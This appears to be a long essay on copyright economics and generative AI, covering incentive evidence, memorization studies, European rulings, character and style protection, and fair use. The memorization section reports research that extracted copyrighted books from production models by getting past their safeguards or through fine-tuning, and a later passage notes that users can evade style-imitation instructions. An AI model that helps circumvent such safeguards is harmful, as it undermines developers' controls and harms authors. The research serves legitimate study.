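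### Whether authors need copyright

The $40,000 example assumes that copiers arrive at once and sell a perfect substitute. Breyer had questioned this in 1970, before he became a judge, in a law review article called "The Uneasy Case for Copyright". He argued that a book's original publisher has a head start and can punish copiers by bringing out its own cheap edition. He added that readers such as schools could agree in advance to pay for a book. American publishers could legally reprint British books without permission until 1891, but he noted that some still paid British authors for early proofs so they could sell the books first. He did not want to abolish copyright in books, but he concluded that the case for it rested on uncertainty about what would happen without it, and that this was a poor reason to make it longer or stronger.

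Barry Tyerman defended copyright in a reply the following year. Landes and Posner accept several of Breyer's points and add that some copies are poor substitutes for the original and that a professor may publish for a promotion. But they think the original publisher's head start has shrunk as copying has become faster and better. If the publisher of the novel could sell 4,000 copies before the first rival edition appeared, it would not need copyright. Printers in 1850 might have taken weeks to set a rival edition, while a scanner now takes minutes. Landes and Posner also don't think copyright is shown to be unnecessary by the fact that publishing flourished before the first copyright statute. Copying then made up a larger share of the total cost, and the Stationers' Company's monopoly gave publishers some of the same protection as copyright.

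They also predict that without copyright, people would write different books and publish them differently. Publishers would keep release dates secret to protect their head start, and would favour fads that sell out before copiers can react. Authors would show their work to fewer people and rely more on contracts that forbid copying. These predictions are plausible and matter for AI, but Landes and Posner offer little evidence for them. They mostly show that existing doctrines are consistent with efficiency, which a doctrine can be without producing any extra books.

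### Operas, poets and films

The best historical evidence that copyright encourages creation comes from Italian opera. Parts of northern Italy that came under French control early received France's copyright law, while states that Napoleon took later received his civil code, which did not include it. Which states got copyright therefore depended on geography and war, not on lobbying by composers. Michela Giorcelli and Petra Moser use this difference in *Copyrights and Creativity* (2020). They assembled data on 2,598 operas that premiered in eight Italian states between 1770 and 1900, then compared changes in states with copyright to changes in states without it.

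Italian states that adopted copyright produced significantly more new operas than states that did not. The operas were also better, judging by their success at the time and by how long theatres kept performing them. The comparison is a strong one because anything that affected all of Italy, such as a change in musical taste, should show up in both groups of states. Some of the increase came from composers who moved to the states with copyright, though, which benefited Milan but not necessarily opera as a whole. The comparison is also only between having some copyright and having none. Giorcelli and Moser found much weaker evidence that longer terms helped, which roughly fits the arithmetic in *Eldred*.

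More pay does not always produce more work. The economist F. M. Scherer pointed out that Giuseppe Verdi, who grew rich on fees for his scores, composed less as his income rose. A novelist who can live on one bestseller for ten years may also take that long to write the next book.

The costs of a longer term are easier to see. *Dead poets' property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2018) studies a British law of 1814 that gave every book at least 28 years of copyright. Under the earlier Statute of Anne, a book got 14 years, and another 14 only if its author was still alive. The new law therefore doubled the term for books by dead authors, while most living authors gained much less. The researchers compared the prices of the two groups' books and found that doubling the term was associated with a price rise of roughly 50 percent. With more years of control, a publisher could sell an expensive edition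 to eager readers and make everyone else wait longer for a cheap one.

The study estimates the size of Macaulay's tax on readers. It can't show whether the extension produced any new writing, and it covers expensive printed books in a country where few people could afford them. But it casts doubt on one claim for the 1998 act. Li and colleagues quote the promise that an extension would improve the "volume, vitality and accessibility of the public domain", though for at least the first 20 years readers got the opposite.

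The internet provided a test in the other direction by weakening copyright without any change in the statute. Napster, which let people share music files for free, appeared in 1999. According to Waldfogel, an economist at the University of Minnesota, US revenue from physical recordings fell from $12.8 billion in 1999 to $5.5 billion in 2008, and total revenue fell by a third even with digital sales included. Under the simple version of the incentive argument, musicians and labels should have produced less.

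They did not. Waldfogel (2011), in *Bye, Bye, Miss American Pie*, compared the number of new albums with the number before Napster and with the earlier trend, and found no sign that the supply of new music had changed. The following year Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, turned to quality, which is harder to measure. He built three indexes:

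- Critics: 88 rankings, such as "best of the decade" lists, from the United States, England, Canada and Ireland, covering more than 16,000 works released between 1960 and 2007.
- Radio: how often stations in 2004 to 2008 played songs from each year, after allowing for the fact that stations play all songs less as they age.
- Sales: gold and platinum awards, which require sales of at least 500,000 copies, with a similar allowance for age.

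The critics' index was falling in the late 1990s and was stable after 2000. The radio and sales indexes rose substantially after 1999. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (2012) points out that nobody can know how much good music there would have been without file sharing, and perhaps there would have been a golden age. Critics and radio programmers also have their own habits, but the measures mostly agree, which is reassuring.

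Waldfogel's explanation is that the cost of making and releasing music fell at the same time as revenue, and that independent labels made up for lost output. If piracy cuts the margin on the $40,000 novel from $10 to $5, the publisher needs to sell 8,000 copies instead of 4,000. But if new technology also cuts the cost of the novel to $10,000, the publisher needs to sell only 2,000, and more novels will be worth publishing than before. Music after Napster shows that income can fall a long way without hurting creation if costs fall faster, so it is poor evidence that copyright doesn't matter.

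Indian film is the contrasting case. *Piracy and new product creation* (Telang and Waldfogel, 2018) examines Bollywood between 1985 and 2000, when video recorders and cable television made films easy to pirate and nothing made them much cheaper to produce. Revenue fell by a third to a half for films of similar popularity, and the number of new films, which had grown steadily since 1960, fell markedly. Telang and Waldfogel estimate a supply elasticity between 0.2 and 0.7, meaning that a 10 percent fall in revenue goes with a fall of 2 to 7 percent in the number of films. They describe the evidence as suggestive, which is fair because the study has no comparison group like the Italian states, and other changes in India in those years may have contributed to the decline.

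Their range still allows a rough guess about the effect of the 1998 term extension at issue in *Eldred*. If the extension raised expected income by half a percent, an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.7 implies one to three extra works for every thousand. An estimate from Bollywood may not apply to American novelists, but it would have to be many times too low for the extension to have encouraged much new work.

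### Bargaining in the laboratory

It is hard to isolate an author's thinking from historical evidence. The law professors Christopher Buccafusco and Christopher Sprigman have tried to do so with experiments. In one, published in 2011, painters entered a contest with a $100 prize. The researchers asked the painters what price they would accept for their chance of winning, and asked a second group what they would pay for the same chance. They told a third group that they owned paintings made by someone else, and asked what they would accept. The painters wanted more than four times what the buyers offered and nearly twice what the owners wanted.

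Everyone in the experiment was pricing the same chance at a cash prize, so love of the painting should not have mattered. The painters most likely overrated their own work. Landes and Posner's model depends on authors and users agreeing on a price, as does any plan for licensing books to AI developers. If authors routinely ask for four times what buyers think a work is worth, many sensible deals won't happen, and Gordon's market failure will be more common than the cost of paperwork would suggest. Standard rates for large groups of works might avoid some of this haggling.

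In later work with Zachary Burns, Sprigman and Buccafusco found that photographers would give up a substantial amount of money for credit. Credit is therefore part of creators' reward, though the US incentive argument largely ignores it. With Stefan Bechtold, the pair also studied how people choose between borrowing an existing solution and creating their own, and found that the choices often did not match what an economic model would recommend.

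These experiments involve small sums and short tasks. Spending twenty minutes on a puzzle for a few dollars is different from deciding whether to quit a job to write a novel. None of the studies compared how much people created with and without copyright. They are useful mainly as tests of the assumption that creators respond to money in a calculating way, which seems approximate at best given the results.

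### When the first expression is cheap

Copyright's economic case depends on upfront costs like the $40,000. In *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2025) put the marginal cost of a poem from a model such as Anthropic's Claude at about one cent. If a publisher can produce a passable thriller for $400, it can recover that cost with 40 sales at a $10 margin, and it could probably make those sales before any copier noticed.

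Book publishing already shows some effects of lower costs. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* reports that Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 80,000–100,000 in 2020 and early 2021 to about 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, treat writing a book as a decision to enter a market, which people make if they expect the benefit, including the pleasure of writing, to exceed the cost. They quote one company that promises a finished book in under 30 minutes. The revised version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, estimates that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-generated text.

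Copyright law did not get stronger over those years, so this is the clearest case yet of output rising because costs fell. The makers of the new books also don't seem to care much about copyright. An American author normally has to register a work before suing, yet US registrations of books and similar works rose only from 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024. This is weak evidence, because self-published authors often skipped registration before AI and the figures stop before the steepest part of the rise in titles. Readers used the AI books less than others, so the value to readers rose far less than the number of titles, which tripled.

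Goldstein and Salib argue that if AI can produce new works as well as people can, and far more cheaply, the state has no reason to grant people a monopoly over theirs. They think AI had not reached this point for books in October 2025, because the best human novelists were still much better, so they would keep ordinary copyright in many written works for now. But they would not let authors control AI training on their work even now. As long as Claude is bad at poetry, they argue, readers will keep buying from human poets, who don't need protection from it. Once Claude is good at poetry, it can supply the public with poems, and there is no longer a need to pay people to write them.

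They admit some exceptions. AI might be able to write in any existing style but unable to invent one, in which case human poets would need a reason to keep inventing. AI might also invent well, but at great expense. They consider neither very likely, and note that OpenAI's price per million tokens fell 99 percent between 2023 and 2025. If developers need new human work, they can hire writers, as they already pay many people to produce training data. A reader who wants great poetry could pay $20 a month for a model that writes poems for her alone.

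The dilemma leaves out a middle case. A machine-written thriller can take sales from a human one without being as good. If it costs $1 and is nearly as entertaining, it might cut the sales of a $15 thriller from 4,000 copies to 3,000, and then nobody will publish the human one. Landes and Posner's model already allows for this, since demand for any one book falls as the number of competing books rises. Goldstein and Salib could reply that readers chose the cheap thriller and that this is just competition. That reply is good if the machine's skill owes nothing to human thrillers, but weaker if the model learned from them, because their authors then supplied an input and received nothing for it, and the supply of that input may shrink. There is little sign of this so far. According to Reimers and Waldfogel, authors who were active before the new models arrived have kept up their output of books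 without AI text.

Hiring writers would solve only part of that problem. A developer that pays $40,000 for an original novel as training data gains an advantage over its rivals only if they can't train on it too. If anyone can train on published books for free, the developer would do better to keep the novel private. Its model might improve, but the public wouldn't get to read the book. Landes and Posner similarly predicted that without copyright, authors would circulate their work narrowly and rely on contracts.

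Goldstein and Salib also suggest that copyright could shrink to cover only works that are provably novel, as patents do. Landes and Posner considered that rule and rejected it, because people disagree about novelty in fiction much more than in machinery, and a publisher would not know before a lawsuit whether it held a copyright. Some of the evidence that AI makes invention cheap also does not apply to copyright. Goldstein and Salib's clearest example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which does in minutes what used to take laboratories months. But the shape of a protein is a fact, and copyright has never covered facts. They also describe intellectual property as a reward for "new ideas", although copyright protects only the expression of ideas.

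Copyright protects a biographer's wording but not the facts she uncovers, so a rival may reuse her findings but has had to spend time writing a separate book. AI makes that rewriting almost effortless, while the interviews take as much work as ever. Easier writing weakens the case for protecting expression in one respect, but it also makes the lack of protection for research more serious. Extending copyright to facts would solve the biographer's problem, but it would do great harm because later historians could not use those facts freely.

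In another reply, *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, Bracha (2024) accepts that copyright should not shield authors from cheap machines but doubts that this has large implications. Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that copyright is concerned with whether an artist can recoup the cost of a specific work. Bracha considers the fear that AI will displace human artists in the market for new works a real problem, but one that other policies should address. On this account, a human novel that costs $40,000 to produce needs protection from people who reprint it, however cheap other novels become. Bracha agrees with Goldstein and Salib that training should be free, but for a different reason, which is that nobody reads the copies developers make strictly for training.

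Bracha's distinction seems right for reprinting, and Goldstein and Salib's own position for the present is close to it. It is harder to apply to style. Landes and Posner placed techniques such as the sonnet and stream-of-consciousness narration between idea and expression. They argued for leaving these techniques free because writing a good sonnet is harder than copying one, so imitators would be slow and clumsy and the originator would have time to profit. A model can now write a competent sonnet in seconds. But if the law gave the first writer control over a style to make up for the lost time, every later poet would need permission to use it, and the cost of writing would rise for people as well as machines.

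## Deciding whether protected expression has been taken

An author who sues over a generative model has to show that somebody copied her expression, not just her premise, facts or style. This is easy for the developer's training copies, which contain whole books. It is harder to tell whether the trained model contains a book, or whether a story it writes for a user takes too much from one. Developers distribute the model and users see the stories, so the answers determine how far an author's rights reach beyond the developer's own machines.

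### How much of a book a model holds

Chomsky's nonsense sentence shows that a model can retain one famous line. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models retain whole books. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) offers lawyers a more exact definition of memorization, under which a model has memorized a particular work if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that work. Memorization happens during training, so a model may have memorized a novel without ever outputting a line of it. Researchers usually detect memorization by getting the model to output the text, which they call extraction.

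The usual test for memorization gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checks whether it continues with the other 50. A model picks each token partly by chance, so it may get the passage right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the probability of the model getting all 50 right. Even a model that gives every correct token a 90 percent chance has only about a 0.5 percent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of doing so. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1 percent, or one in a thousand.

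The researchers checked whether a threshold of one in a thousand was too lenient by trying the method on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel published after Meta had finished gathering data for its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the passage most likely to be reproduced had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion. A passage that reaches one in a thousand is therefore almost certainly memorized.

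The researchers ran the test every ten characters through 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection, on 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They chose half of the books at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta, such as *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. For two books, the table gives the share of the text in passages that each model would reproduce at least 1 percent of the time, and at least half the time. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

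| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the 200 books look like *Sandman Slim*, but Llama 3.1 70B also memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984* and about half of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. When the researchers gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the 304-page book. Averages obscure these cases, since the same model memorized only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, close to the one percent Meta cited to the Copyright Office.

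Nobody fully understands why models memorize some books more than others. Fame makes memorization more likely, probably because popular books appear in many places online. The developer's choices matter too, since models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba memorized only about 4 and 6 percent of *The Alchemist*.

Commercial products are harder to test, because their developers add filters and train them to refuse such requests. In late summer 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them on *Harry Potter*. They recovered 95.8 percent of the book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request. The researchers had to get past safeguards in the other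 two, and GPT-4.1 still stopped after the first chapter. Across all eleven copyrighted books they tested, most attempts recovered 10 percent or less.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) examines fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a commercial model further on their own text. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7 percent of 81 books, in fragments of at most 26 words. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of some books by other authors, with single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, worked about as well, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories did very little. Woolf's novels contain nothing from *The Handmaid's Tale*, the book tested in that comparison, so the recovered text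 must already have been in the models, hidden by their safeguards.

The headline figure needs some care because it counts any match of five words or more. It averaged 49 percent across books by authors other than Murakami, but three-quarters of that came from matches of fewer than ten words, some of which would be ordinary phrases. Runs of 50 words or more covered only about 3 percent of the average book. The most extreme case was Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, with 69 percent of the book in long runs from GPT-4o. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may retain more or less of the text.

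### Whether the model is itself a copy

US law defines a copy as a material object that fixes a work so that people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A DVD is a copy, although people need a player to see the film. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is also a copy of any work it has memorized. If the model can output the text, they reason, the text must be in the weights, because "there is nowhere else it could be". They take no position on whether such a copy infringes.

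The economist Tyler Cowen made fun of this kind of reasoning. He wrote that if you measure a toothpick in exactly the right units and convert the number into English, you can find today's *New York Times* in it, so the *Times* should sue the toothpick company. In his example, the person choosing the units supplies all the information. A model is different because training has made it far more likely to produce some texts than others.

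Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that a model can contain information about its training data without containing a copy of it. An encrypted file whose key nobody has is arguably not a copy of the book that was encrypted. Researchers can also reconstruct a picture from the brain scan of someone looking at it, but this doesn't establish that the brain contains a copy of the picture. The paper points out that researchers who extract a book from a model usually prompt it with text from that book, so they supply part of what they claim to find. It adds that courts normally look for a deliberate act of copying, and that the person who types the prompts performs that act.

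The point about supplying text is fair against the 50-token test, since Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wanted a whole book that way would already need half of it. It is much weaker against their *Harry Potter* result, where they put in a few words and got out 300 pages. In Haviv and colleagues' terms, the key to the file is the opening of the novel, which anyone can look up. The point about deliberate acts affects who is responsible for printing a page, but has little to do with whether the weights contain it. On this evidence, Llama 3.1 70B is probably a copy of *Harry Potter*, but it is not a copy of *Sandman Slim*.

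Differences in memorization from book to book cause problems for both authors and AI companies. Cooper and colleagues doubt that authors can sue as a group over memorization, since a model may have memorized one plaintiff's book but not another's. But if Llama is a copy of *Harry Potter*, each download distributes another copy, and they conservatively estimate a million downloads. A company that keeps its model on its own servers would avoid that problem, though Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly. Fair use might still excuse the copy.

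The incentive argument only modestly supports treating the model as a copy. People who want a free *Harry Potter* have easier ways to get one, so the text inside the model probably costs J. K. Rowling few sales. Calling the model a copy would mainly give her bargaining power.

### Munich and London

Two European courts ruled on this within about a week of each other in November 2025 and reached opposite results. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT recited in response to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible, rather than the user. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court ruled that both the recited text and the memorized text inside the model can be infringing copies. This conclusion was easier to reach under EU law than it might be under US law, because the EU's 2001 directive covers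 direct or indirect reproduction "by any means and in any form".

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an article under the statute. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

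The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich judges had seen the model output the lyrics. Getty's lawyers got its watermark to appear in generated pictures, which Haviv and colleagues note they did by closely imitating the wording of Getty's captions, but this did not show that the model could reproduce a photograph. An English judge who saw a model reproduce a novel could follow Smith's reasoning and still find a copy.

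Both cases went to appeal. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says that Getty was taking its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Getty's appeal can't settle whether training in Britain infringes copyright, because Getty gave up the claim that raised the question.

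The Munich court sided with GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, whose service generates songs. The case concerned six hits, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". GEMA complained that Suno had stored the songs and produced versions hard to tell from the originals, according to ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). Suno denied copying them directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. The court barred Suno from reproducing the songs or training on them without permission, and ordered it to disclose its profits. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages, though the court has not set the amount. This judgment was not final either.

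### A newspaper article

To decide whether an output infringes, a US court asks whether the defendant copied the earlier work at all, and then whether the defendant took enough protected expression. Direct proof of copying is rare, so a jury may infer it if the defendant had access to the earlier work and the two works are similar. The court sets aside facts, ideas and stock elements, and what remains determines how close a copy must be to infringe. A news report or a plain product photograph gets "thin" protection, which covers only near-identical copying, while a novel with many invented characters gets "thick" protection, which also covers much rewording.

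A near-verbatim passage takes protected expression under either standard. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, the *New York Times* compared a long passage from GPT-4 with its own investigation of the city's taxi trade. GPT-4 had replaced "priorities" with "key initiatives" and skipped a few sentences about Mayor Bill de Blasio, but the rest was nearly identical. Anyone may report that more than 950 drivers had filed for bankruptcy, but the *Times* holds the copyright in the paragraphs around that fact.

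OpenAI answered that the *Times* had manipulated the model with unusual prompts containing anywhere from a sentence to several paragraphs of the article. The legal basis for this answer comes partly from a 2008 case about Cablevision, a cable company that let subscribers record programmes on its equipment. An appeals court held that the subscribers made the copies, because they chose the programmes and pressed the button. Haviv and colleagues think the same principle protects AI developers from liability for copies that users go out of their way to extract. The comparison isn't very close, though, because a recorder can copy any programme, while a model can recite only what its developer trained it on, and the *Times* did not choose the training material.

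Cooper and colleagues sensibly suggest dividing responsibility according to how much prompting it takes to produce the text. The case against the developer is strong when a simple prompt is enough, as it was in Munich, and weaker when a user has to try hundreds or thousands. The case also depends on evidence, and Ahmed and colleagues note that in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the authors who sued failed to show that the models could produce substantial parts of their books.

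The EU's highest court is considering a case about AI outputs. An adviser to the court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to.

### Darth Vader on a surfboard

A new picture of Darth Vader surfing can infringe copyright even though it copies no frame of any film. US courts protect a character apart from the works it appears in if it is distinctive and consistent enough for people to recognize. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), an appeals court protected the Batmobile on this basis against a man who built replicas, although the car looked quite different in the 1966 television series and the 1989 film. Haviv and colleagues use the example of Super Mario. Anyone may invent a video game plumber, but one whom players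 would recognize as Mario can infringe even in a new pose, scene or drawing style.

Memorization is a poor test for this kind of copying, because a model can learn Mario's cap, moustache and overalls from thousands of pictures and draw him without retaining any one of them. Haviv and colleagues cite research in which image models produced recognizable characters from generic prompts that didn't name them. If a user asks for "a villain in black armour" and gets Vader, it is hard to argue that the user did the copying.

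Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Disney and Universal say Midjourney's models can generate characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, according to *Midjourney*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA (Сизов, 2026). Midjourney replies that training on images of copyrighted characters is fair use, but that defence doesn't address whether its outputs are too similar to the characters. The studios seem to have a much easier argument than Midjourney on similarity, since they need to show only that viewers would recognize the character and that it is distinctive enough to protect.

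Midjourney also wants to limit its responsibility for what its users ask for. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed when internet providers are liable for their customers' infringement, and Midjourney asked the trial court to trim the studios' case on that basis. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

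The parties were still gathering evidence in the autumn of 2026. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. Moon's *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court* (2026) reports that Midjourney wants to see how the studios use AI. A judge had limited that disclosure to images and videos for consumers. Midjourney argues that if the studios train models on unlicensed work for their own storyboards, the practice is an industry custom. That might help its fair use defence, but it wouldn't affect whether a generated image of Vader resembles the character.

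Protection for characters survives AI fairly well because AI doesn't change the reason for it. The rule reserves sequels, toys and spin-offs for whoever paid to develop the character. Image generators make unauthorized versions more numerous, but the rule never depended on characters being hard to draw, since plenty of ten-year-olds can draw Bart Simpson.

### A borrowed style

Suppose a reader asks a model for a ghost story in the style of a living horror novelist. The model writes a new story with new characters, but it uses the novelist's short chapters and her habit of ending them on a question. A court that sets aside ideas and stock devices will find little left to compare. In a lawsuit against Stability AI, some visual artists tried to avoid this problem by arguing that the outputs were derivative works, meaning adaptations of the art in the training data. A judge dismissed that claim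 in 2023, and the artists still had to show that the outputs were similar to their protected expression.

Copyright doesn't protect style, mainly because later authors need to use it. Short chapters and closing questions are tools, like the sonnet, and the novelist learned them from someone else. The other reason is that an imitator needed skill and time, so the originator could profit first, a delay that Landes and Posner relied on. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argues that the system worked well "in a world where the expression of ideas was hard".

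Imitating an author's distinctive style is no longer hard. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by one of their group, Tuhin Chakrabarty, in which models further trained on an author's books wrote high-quality passages in that style without copying the author's sentences. If a horror novelist publishes one book a year, a skilled human imitator might also manage one, while someone with a model could put out a hundred in a week.

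AI has therefore removed the delay that protected the novelist, but writers still need access to literary tools. The number of sales she loses to the hundred imitations belongs in the analysis of market harm.

### Two pictures of the same penguins

Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, argues that generative AI undermines both the idea–expression distinction and the test of substantial similarity. He discloses that he was then representing Stability AI in the artists' lawsuit.

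He starts with a painting of a comet over a beach at sunset. Nobody can own that idea, but a painter owns her version of it, including the brushstrokes, colours and composition, which are most of the work. Someone who types the same idea into Midjourney has a picture in seconds, and the machine has produced the expression that copyright exists to reward. The distinction between idea and expression used to direct that reward to the person who did the hard work, but now the person may have done none of it. Who, if anyone, owns such a picture is a separate dispute.

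For the same reason, the similarity test works less well for AI-generated images. Lemley imagines two people who each ask Midjourney for an impressionist painting of penguins having a picnic on a beach. The pictures may look alike even though neither person has seen the other's. Between human artists, a strong enough resemblance would normally suggest copying. In 1976, for example, George Harrison lost a lawsuit because a judge decided that he had unconsciously copied an earlier hit. The penguin pictures look alike because two people had the same simple idea and used the same model. Someone could also use another person's exact prompt and get a very different picture, since the model adds a random element each time.

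Lemley concludes that where both sides used AI, courts should rely much less on similarity and much more on access, meaning evidence that the defendant saw the plaintiff's prompt. Access will be hard to prove because most people keep their prompts private. But Lemley thinks it may be right for copyright to matter less if machines supply most of the expression cheaply, because it would then have less to encourage.

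The argument is persuasive about two people with penguins but much weaker when the plaintiff wrote or drew the earlier work herself. If a model's output shares 50 consecutive words with her novel, coincidence is not a realistic explanation, as the test on *Great Big Beautiful Life* showed. Access may even become easier to prove, because the studios' lawyers can search Midjourney's training data for images of Darth Vader, whereas the judge in George Harrison's case had to infer what Harrison subconsciously remembered.

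Lemley also set aside outputs that resemble a particular training work, because he expected them to be rare. In an experiment he cited, ChatGPT produced little resembling *Harry Potter* when asked only for a story about children at a wizarding school, but it produced several pages of the book when the request began with the book's first paragraph. A year later he co-wrote the study by Cooper and colleagues that extracted nearly the whole book from Llama. Both results fit his view that most outputs resemble no single work, but they also show that the exceptions can be very large and tend to involve the most valuable books.

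The innocent user is a harder problem. Suppose that a woman asks a model for a verse for her parents' anniversary, gets four lines from a song she has never heard, and publishes them on a card. US copyright law doesn't require intent, so she could be liable, even though Harrison, unlike her, had probably heard the song he copied. The law excuses a writer who arrives at somebody else's paragraph by accident, and the woman resembles that writer. But she did not write the lines, which came from the song through the model.

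If courts excuse the user completely, anyone could take a song by running it through a model and claiming ignorance. If they hold the user fully responsible, careful people will avoid using AI to create, which is an odd result for a law meant to encourage creation. It seems better to put most of the loss on the developer, who chose the training data and can compare outputs with it before the user sees them. The Munich court did roughly this when it held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics. US courts could reach the same result, but they would have to find that the developer, and not only the user, made the copy.

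### What it would cost to own a style

One response to the horror novelist's problem is to let her own her style, which would require a judge to define it. Ernest Hemingway is famous for short sentences and few adjectives, but many journalists also write that way, and some did so before him. A court could compare two paragraphs for matching words, but it would have no comparable way to decide how many short sentences are too many. A novelist would have no way to know in advance whether her next book was legal.

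Companies would also often own the right. An employer owns what its staff create on the job, so a film studio would own the look its animators developed there. An animator who left might need her old employer's permission to keep drawing in her own style. Record labels and publishers with big catalogues could claim whole genres, and the claims would last for most of a century if the usual terms applied. New artists would be hurt the most, because they nearly always start by imitating someone.

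Giving one writer control over a manner of writing would also raise a constitutional difficulty, because it would restrict what everyone else could say and how. The Supreme Court said in *Eldred* and again in *Golan* that the idea–expression distinction helps reconcile copyright with free speech. Lemley thinks the distinction matters even more since 2023, when the Court cut back fair use for new works of art that build on old ones.

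A narrower right might apply only to imitations made by machine. This would leave human apprentices free to imitate while addressing the increased speed of imitation. But it would be difficult to enforce now that so many books combine human and machine writing. A writer who drafts with a model and revises by hand would have to prove how much of the resemblance was her own. Copyright holders in old works would also have a reason to accuse any new rival of using AI.

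Some developers already limit imitation by instructing their models not to copy the styles of living artists. This requires no new legal right, leaves human writers free to imitate styles, and doesn't require courts to define a style. But users can easily get around the instruction by describing a novelist's short chapters and closing questions without naming the novelist, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the instruction out.

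## Judging whether training is a new purpose

Developers generally admit that they copy whole books to train their models, but they argue that this is fair use because training is transformative, with a purpose the books never had. Since the 1990s, US courts applying the first fair use factor have relied mainly on whether a use is transformative. The AI cases depend largely on whether a judge looks for the new purpose in the training or in the product that comes out of it.

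### A Salinger biography and a rap song

Pierre Leval, then a federal trial judge in Manhattan, ruled in 1986 that a biographer of J. D. Salinger could quote from the novelist's unpublished letters. An appeals court reversed him. Leval thought judges had no shared idea of what fair use was for, and in 1990 he proposed one in a *Harvard Law Review* article, "Toward a Fair Use Standard". He reasoned that if the law gives authors control over copying in order to enrich the public, judges should excuse copying that enriches the public in a new way. He called a use transformative if it treated the original as raw material for new information, aesthetics or insights. Under this test, quoting a letter to show how Salinger treated his friends is transformative, but reprinting the letters for his fans is not, because it only replaces the original.

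Leval did not think that a transformative purpose settled a case, since a copier could still take too much or ruin the author's market.

The Supreme Court adopted his idea in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about 2 Live Crew's parody of a Roy Orbison song. Justice Souter asked whether the new song merely replaced the old one or added something "with a further purpose or different character". He wrote that transformative works generally advance copyright's goal, and that the more transformative a work is, the less it matters that the copier makes money. He also looked for a reason to borrow from that particular song. A parodist has to echo a song to make fun of it. Someone who borrows a famous tune to get attention, or "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh", has a much weaker claim to fair use.

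### Copying every word

Leval and Souter were thinking of people like biographers and songwriters, who add expression of their own, but a search engine adds none. Google scanned more than 20 million books for Google Books, which lets people search the full text and read short snippets. The Authors Guild, an organization of American writers, sued. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, ruled for Google in an opinion by Leval, who was by then a judge on that court.

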